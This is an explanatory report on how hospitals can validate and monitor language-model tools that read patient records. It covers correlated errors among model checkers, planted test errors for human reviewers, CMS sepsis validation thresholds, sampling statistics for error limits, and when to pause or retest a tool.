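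Agreement among several models can be weaker evidence than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on general language tasks. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent votes would almost never agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem could grow as models improve.

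Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If both have the same error rate, it becomes:

share of false claims both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of false claims that each checker accepts, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% would.

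Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests. In this example, that drop would reduce the share both checkers accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each checker's error rate from 20% to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it more, to 6.8%. In their tests of general true-or-false claims, pairing different families made little consistent difference. A hospital should therefore choose a second model mainly for its accuracy on the hospital's own records.

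The overlap may have been smaller in Tan and colleagues' study because their questions had many possible wrong answers. Two models that both get a pass-or-fail question wrong must give the same answer. Comparing the times and passages behind each result would reveal more disagreements than comparing the final results.

### Using a second model as a checker

A hospital can also use a second model to check the first model's output against the record. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested such model judges in radiology. Six models summarized the records of 30 patients who had abdominal CT scans. Groups of three radiologists and six model judges then rated the 180 summaries.

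The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For most judges, W was between about 0.6 and 0.76 on whether a summary was relevant and complete. W was only 0.37 to 0.55 on whether a summary contained fabrications. With only two sets of ratings, unrelated ratings produce a W of about 0.5. If the researchers compared each judge separately with the radiologists' consensus, agreement on fabrications was close to chance.

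One model judge accepted a statement that a patient abused alcohol, although the record did not mention it. Another reported that a chest X-ray was missing from a record that contained it. Borisov and colleagues advise against using model judges to search for fabrications. Their judges were medium-sized open models, and today's best models may do much better, but a hospital should test any checker on known errors before relying on it.

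A model judge can still be useful for adding cases to the review queue. A false alarm means a person spends a few minutes checking a correct answer, but if the hospital lets the model remove cases from the queue, every error it accepts goes into use without human review. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes a cautious way to reduce human screening in literature reviews. People first screen 10% to 20% of the papers to test the models, and can stop if the results are poor. If they continue, the three models decide only the papers on which they all agree.

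### Limiting workload and testing reviewers

A hospital should measure how long a careful review takes and use that to work out how many outputs its staff can check. If each review takes six minutes, 200 reviews take 20 hours. When the model produces more outputs, the hospital can add reviewers or check a smaller share, but it should not quietly shorten each review. Logs can show which approvals came too quickly for anyone to have opened the record, but not whether a slower reviewer was paying attention.

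Planted test errors measure that more directly. A quality team takes outputs with verified answers, changes some of them, and mixes them into the normal queue. The changes should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as replacing the time of a dose with the billing time. The software must restore the correct answers before anyone uses the results. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

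Medical researchers have used planted errors in simulations, including the study of patient messages, but the practice of routinely using them to measure named reviewers comes mostly from other fields. If eight planted errors a week were divided evenly among four reviewers, each reviewer would see about 20 in ten weeks. A reviewer who caught 7 of those would have a measured catch rate of 35%, but the true rate could be from about 18% to 57%. It is therefore better to combine results across reviewers at first, and to look for types of error that most of them miss.

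The team should also count how often reviewers change correct answers, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Staff should know about the tests, but not which outputs are tests. Planted errors may also help keep reviewers vigilant, because vigilance tends to decline when reviewers rarely see an error.

The results can guide a short checklist. Asking "Is the time correct?" invites a quick yes, so each item should require the reviewer to find something in the record:

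| Error that reviewers may miss | What the review form could ask for |
|---|---|
| A time from the wrong entry | The time in the medication record |
| A wrongly expanded abbreviation | Another entry that confirms the diagnosis |
| An omission from a summary | The patient's allergies and current drugs, entered before the summary appears |
| A patient wrongly excluded from a measure | The order or note that meets the exclusion |

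These prompts are based on errors described in earlier studies. A hospital should compare catch rates on planted errors before and after adding them, and remove any prompt that doesn't raise the rate, because each prompt takes time. An extra 30 seconds per output adds up to 100 minutes over 200 reviews, enough for about 16 more reviews at six minutes each.

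## Setting error limits, sampling outputs and monitoring after launch

A hospital has to find out whether the errors its reviewers miss are few enough for the intended use. To do this, it has to choose an error limit before launch and check samples of the output against that limit for as long as the tool is in use. One such limit already applies to the quality data that US hospitals report to the government.

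### The federal limit for hospital data

CMS checks reported data by having a trained abstractor reread some of the records. For fiscal year (FY) 2027 payments, which depend on 2024 records, it planned to check up to 400 hospitals, according to *Overview of FY 2027 Inpatient Data Validation Efforts for Hospitals Selected Randomly* (Feilmeier, 2024). CMS picks up to half of them at random and targets the rest for reasons such as an earlier failure or rapidly changing data. A hospital whose results shift suddenly after it adopts a model could therefore be targeted.

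The abstractor re-reads up to eight sepsis cases per hospital each quarter, or up to 32 a year. A hospital that does not meet the reporting program's requirements loses one-fourth of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates, according to a fact sheet from CMS (2026).

The comparison covers only the measure's final result. A case counts as a match if the hospital and the federal abstractor reach the same result, even if they disagree on one answer, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of FY 2024 Inpatient Data Validation Efforts for Targeted Hospitals* (2022). In the invented sepsis case, the model mistook the billing time for the time of the dose and turned a pass into a failure, which would be a mismatch. If the nurse had given the drug at 10:00 and the charge had posted at 10:45, both times would have met the deadline, and the case would count as a match despite the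 same mistake.

CMS then calculates a confidence interval for the hospital's agreement rate, and the hospital passes if the upper end is at least 75%. One hospital asked whether an interval from 66% to 97% would fail. The Quality Reporting Center answered that the hospital would pass, but that CMS might target it the following year because the lower end was not above 75%. The middle of that interval is 81.5%, so a hospital can pass even if the federal abstractor disagrees with nearly one result in five.

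A record that the hospital fails to send on time counts as a mismatch. For electronic measures, however, the FY 2027 rules only require the hospital to send all the records CMS requests, and accuracy doesn't count. From FY 2028, the accuracy of these measures counts too, under a rule CMS adopted in 2024.

Feilmeier gives the same 75% pass mark for FY 2027. Sepsis remains the only chart-abstracted measure the program requires for FY 2028 (Bullock and Arndt, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Requirements for the FY 2028 Payment Determination*, 2026). In June 2026, CMS announced that it had selected hospitals for FY 2029 validation (*Fiscal Year (FY) 2029 Inpatient Hospitals Selected Randomly for Validation*, 2026). The notice does not include a pass mark, so a selected hospital should confirm the current one.

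The FY 2029 check uses records from 2026, but FY 2029 payments begin in October 2028. An error made in January 2026 could reduce a hospital's income almost three years later, far too late to alert the hospital to a failing model.

### Why the federal rule is too lenient for patient care

Under the federal rule, a hospital fails only if there is strong evidence that its true agreement rate is below 75%. A stricter rule would approve a tool only if there were strong evidence, based on the lower end of the confidence interval, that its rate was at least 75%. The table shows how many matching cases a hospital would need under each rule, using 95% Wilson confidence intervals. CMS's own calculation may give slightly different numbers.

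| Cases checked | Matches needed if the upper end must reach 75% | Matches needed if the lower end must reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 (50%) | Impossible, even with 8 |
| 32 | 20 (63%) | 29 (91%) |
| 320 | 225 (70%) | 256 (80%) |

With 32 cases, a hospital could pass the federal check with 12 mismatches, but the stricter rule would allow only three. The federal rule is most lenient with the smallest samples because they give the widest intervals.

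This leniency is reasonable for payment because CMS would be taking money from a hospital based on a few dozen cases, and Rhee and colleagues found that trained people often disagree about sepsis records.

In patient care, uncertainty about a tool's safety should count against it. A hospital that has checked only eight outputs knows almost nothing about how safe a model is, so it shouldn't treat the lack of evidence as a pass. Even under the stricter rule, a limit of 75% would be far too low for most uses that affect patients.

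### What the National Quality Forum's panel recommends

The National Quality Forum convened an expert panel on measures that use AI for public reporting, payment or accreditation. The panel recommends that whoever runs such a program set performance standards for the AI, and that each hospital test the AI on its own records against those standards. The panel did not propose a number for the standards, but its members discussed whether every hospital should have to reach the same accuracy, such as 90%, or whether results could vary above a minimum.

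The panel considers local testing necessary because clinicians in different hospitals write notes differently. This would be a change for hospitals, which usually don't retest a measure that its developer has tested. Some members noted that if a hospital adapts the AI to its own records, the developer's accuracy figures no longer apply. The hospital should then report its results from before and after the change.

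The developer would also complete a summary label listing the AI's intended use, the data used to build and test it, its results for different patient groups, its known risks and a plan for monitoring it. A separate configuration file would record every setting needed to reproduce a result. A hospital that buys a chart-reading tool could ask for both documents, even if it doesn't use the tool for a public measure.

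A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which complicates testing. The panel warns that unless the program specifies which answers to report, hospitals may choose the ones that make them look best. A hospital can avoid this by deciding, before it sees any results, how many times to run the model and how to combine the answers.

The panel also cautions against assuming that a human abstractor is always right. It suggests first measuring how often two people agree on a question, since poor agreement may mean the definition is unclear. When a person and the model disagree, someone should then examine the record to decide which is correct. In the San Diego pilot, a physician sided with the system in four of its ten disagreements with the human process.

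The panel recommends regular monitoring after launch, through random samples or human review, and new validation after any major change in clinical practice or data systems. It could not agree on how large a model update must be to require new validation. Some members wanted to allow models that change over time, while others worried that hospitals' scores would no longer be comparable.

The recommendations are not binding. The National Quality Forum issued them as a draft for public comment in September 2025, so a hospital should look for a final version before treating them as a standard. The panel based much of its discussion on a measure that finds symptoms in notes using fixed rules, which are easier to keep stable than a language model. It acknowledged that small hospitals may not be able to afford all the testing, but did not settle who would pay for it.

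### Fewer routine source checks for health plans

Health plans may soon face fewer outside checks of individual records. HEDIS auditors currently use primary source verification, in which a person traces a reported value back to its original source, such as a patient's chart. From measurement year 2027, plans that meet certain criteria will no longer routinely need this check, according to NCQA's *Modernizing Data Validation for HEDIS®*. NCQA will still use it when there is a specific concern about the data. It scheduled the release of a roadmap with the criteria for fall 2026, and the wider HEDIS audit will continue.

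NCQA plans to replace universal source checks with standardized, largely automated tests of whether data are usable, stable and plausible. These tests can find missing values or impossible dates across millions of records, which manual checks cannot. But they are poorly suited to catching a language model's most troublesome mistakes, because a wrong screening date is still plausible if it falls within the right year. A health plan that uses a model to read charts should keep comparing a sample of the model's findings with the source, even if NCQA stops requiring it.

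### How many outputs to check

A sample with no errors does not show that a model makes none. Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A quick approximation, often called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of outputs checked. No errors in 100 outputs gives an upper bound of about 3%, and no errors in 1,000 gives about 0.3%. Each error that auditors find raises the bound:

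| Errors found in 300 outputs | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

A hospital with a limit of 2% should therefore not approve a tool after finding five errors in 300 outputs, although the observed error rate is only 1.7%. It would have to check more outputs or reduce the errors first.

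The earlier formula for expected harms can help set the error limit. If a tool produces 10,000 outputs a year, each error remaining after review has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the hospital will accept an average of one harm a year, then at most 0.2% of reviewed outputs can contain an error. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, auditors would need to check about 1,500 outputs and find no errors. Few hospitals could repeat that every month, so a use this dangerous needs another safeguard in addition to sampling.

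The aim of monitoring after launch is to notice when errors become more common. Small monthly samples are bad at this. With an error rate of 2%, checking 20 outputs a month (the number of sepsis cases UCSD must report to CMS monthly) finds at least one error in only 33% of months, while checking 150 does so in 95%.

However, one error in 150 outputs is no reason for alarm, because about three are expected at an error rate of 2%. The hospital needs to set a higher number of errors that will trigger action. The table shows two possible triggers and how often each would detect an increase in the error rate from 2% to 6%.

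| Outputs checked per month | Errors that trigger action | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2% | Chance of detecting a rise to 6% that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 6% | 34% |
| 150 | 7 or more | 3% | 80% |

With 150 checks a month, the hospital would have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. With 20 checks, it would have one about every 17 months and would still miss the increase in two months out of three. A hospital that can do only 20 checks a month could combine several months' results, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden change.

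These calculations assume that the sampled errors are unrelated and that auditors catch all of them. Neither is quite true. Suppose the 300 outputs are ten findings from each of 30 patients. If a confusing record tends to cause several errors at once, the sample contains less information than 300 findings from 300 patients. A common correction is:

effective sample size = number of outputs ÷ [1 + (outputs per patient − 1) × correlation]

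With a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same record, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 2.8, or about 107. If auditors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would then be near 3%, not 1%. They should therefore spread the sample over as many patients as possible.

Auditors can miss errors for the same reasons as other reviewers, so the safeguards for routine reviewers, such as having them answer from the record first and planting test errors, suit auditors too. If auditors catch 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.7%.

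### Sampling by patient group and type of error

A random sample of all outputs may include too few patients from a small group. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients speak through an interpreter, so a random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them. Even if auditors found no errors in those 30 records, the group's true error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

The hospital could instead check 150 patients who use an interpreter and 150 who don't. Suppose auditors find 15 errors in the interpreter group (10%) and two in the other group (1.3%). Simply adding the results gives 17 errors in 300, or 5.7%, which is too high because the sample deliberately includes extra patients from the group with more errors. To estimate the overall rate, the hospital has to weight each group by its real share of patients:

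overall error rate = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.3% ≈ 2.2%

With this sample, reviewers can detect a serious problem in one group and still calculate a usable overall rate. The same method works for separate hospitals, clinics or note templates. The National Quality Forum's panel recommends reporting results by patient characteristics too, but notes that these results can be unreliable when data are missing or groups are small.

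Some types of error also need their own samples. A random sample of sepsis cases may include only a handful that the model excluded because the patient chose comfort care. A wrong exclusion removes the patient from the measure, so auditors might check 50 such exclusions each quarter. The panel similarly suggests deliberately choosing likely cases when testing for rare events, because a model can have good overall accuracy and still miss them. The hospital should report these results separately from those of the random sample.

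For lists of overdue patients, the most important sample comes from people who are *not* on the list. In the earlier example, the model left out 90 of 3,000 overdue patients and correctly left out 6,790 up-to-date patients, so only 1.3% of those left off the list were overdue. Auditors who checked 100 of them would find no errors about 27% of the time. They would need to check about 230 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

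### Comparing the raw output, the final version and the source

Auditors need to see what the model originally produced, what the reviewer approved and what the patient's record shows. An invented audit of 300 findings illustrates what each comparison can reveal:

| Model's original answer | Reviewer's final answer | Number of findings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 276 | No error |
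| Wrong | Right | 12 | The reviewer corrected the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | The reviewer missed the error |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | The reviewer introduced an error |

The model was wrong in 21 of the 300 findings (7%). Reviewers corrected 12 of those errors (57%). Twelve final answers (4%) were wrong, made up of the nine errors reviewers didn't correct and three answers they changed from right to wrong.

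If auditors compared only the original and final answers, they would learn the edit rate but not how many errors reviewers had missed. If they compared only the final answers with the records, they would find the 12 remaining errors but would not know whether to improve the model or the review.

If the number of remaining errors rises, a higher error rate in the original output suggests a problem with the model or the records it reads. If that rate is stable but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, they may have too many cases or may have become less careful. With only 21 model errors, though, the true catch rate could be between about 37% and 76%, so the hospital should combine several audits before drawing conclusions about its reviewers.

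The software has to save the original output before anyone edits it, along with the model version, the prompt and the records the model read. Clinicians may later add to or correct a record, and an auditor who sees only the current record could count it as a model error when the output omits a note that did not yet exist.

### When to pause, return to full review or test again

The hospital should decide before launch what will make it change course, because stopping a popular tool is harder once people depend on it. It has three main options. It can pause the tool, have people check every output before use, or test the system again on records with verified answers. The right choice depends on what happened:

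| Event | Immediate action | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model, or staff change the prompt | Keep the old version in use if possible | Test the new version on saved records and a fresh sample |
| A guideline or measure definition changes | Stop applying the old rule to patients it no longer covers | Approve the new rule and rerun all test patients |
| The tool reaches a new patient group, hospital or note template | Check every output for the new group | Meet the error limit in a sample from that group |
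| Auditors find a severe error that could repeat | Pause that type of output and search for other affected patients | Fix the cause and test similar cases |
| Errors in the monthly sample reach the trigger | Check every output | Find the cause and pass a new sample |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Reduce each reviewer's workload | Test the reviewers again |

A single severe error should prompt an investigation, even if the overall error rate is within its limit. If the model missed an unusual sentence in one record, correcting that record may be enough. If it confused two drugs because their names are similar, other patients' records may already contain the same error, and waiting for next month's sample would put more patients at risk.

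A new model version needs testing even if the developer reports that it is more accurate. Suppose the old version makes nine errors in 300 saved records and the new one makes six. The new version may have corrected eight old errors and introduced five new ones. Auditors should read every answer that changed, because one of the new errors could be more dangerous than all eight corrected ones. They also need to test the new version on some fresh records, since staff may have adjusted the prompt to work well on the saved ones.

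Some developers update their models without much warning. A hospital can ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version and advance notice of updates. It can also run the same small set of records through the system each week. A sudden change in the answers would show that something in the system had changed, but this check would not detect gradual changes in the hospital's patients or notes.

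A hospital can return to full review only if it has enough staff. In the earlier example, checking all 1,000 weekly outputs would take 100 hours instead of 20. If the hospital cannot staff the additional 80 hours, reducing the number of outputs or pausing the tool would be better than rushing the reviews.

Pausing can also cause harm. If a clinic stops producing its list of overdue patients and has nothing to replace it, nobody receives a reminder. The clinic could keep the reminders that staff have already confirmed and return to its older coded list while it fixes the model. It should name someone with the authority to make this decision, and staff should practice the fallback before they need it.

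### Oversight of tools already in use

Published studies contain little evidence that hospitals do this kind of monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None of the studies reported a formal system for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The researchers proposed a six-point checklist for overseeing a tool from design through maintenance.

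This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Yesil's short summary does not identify the review, so readers cannot easily check how the researchers chose the studies or defined oversight. A hospital may also monitor a tool without describing the process in a research paper. Another review, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that papers were often inconsistent and selective in reporting the involvement of clinical staff and others.

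The small number of studies is another reason for caution. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of all deployments, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having it. That would be a poor record, but it would not show that oversight had disappeared everywhere.

Even a hospital that monitors its tools may see too few severe errors to recognize a pattern. The National Quality Forum's panel therefore proposed a central system for reporting failures and unintended effects, similar to those that collect reports of harm from drugs. ECRI, a US patient safety organization, took a step toward such a system in August 2026 by opening its reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). If one hospital finds that a model confuses two drugs, its report could help others look for the same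 mistake. But such reports can't show how common an error is, because they include only errors that someone noticed and chose to report.
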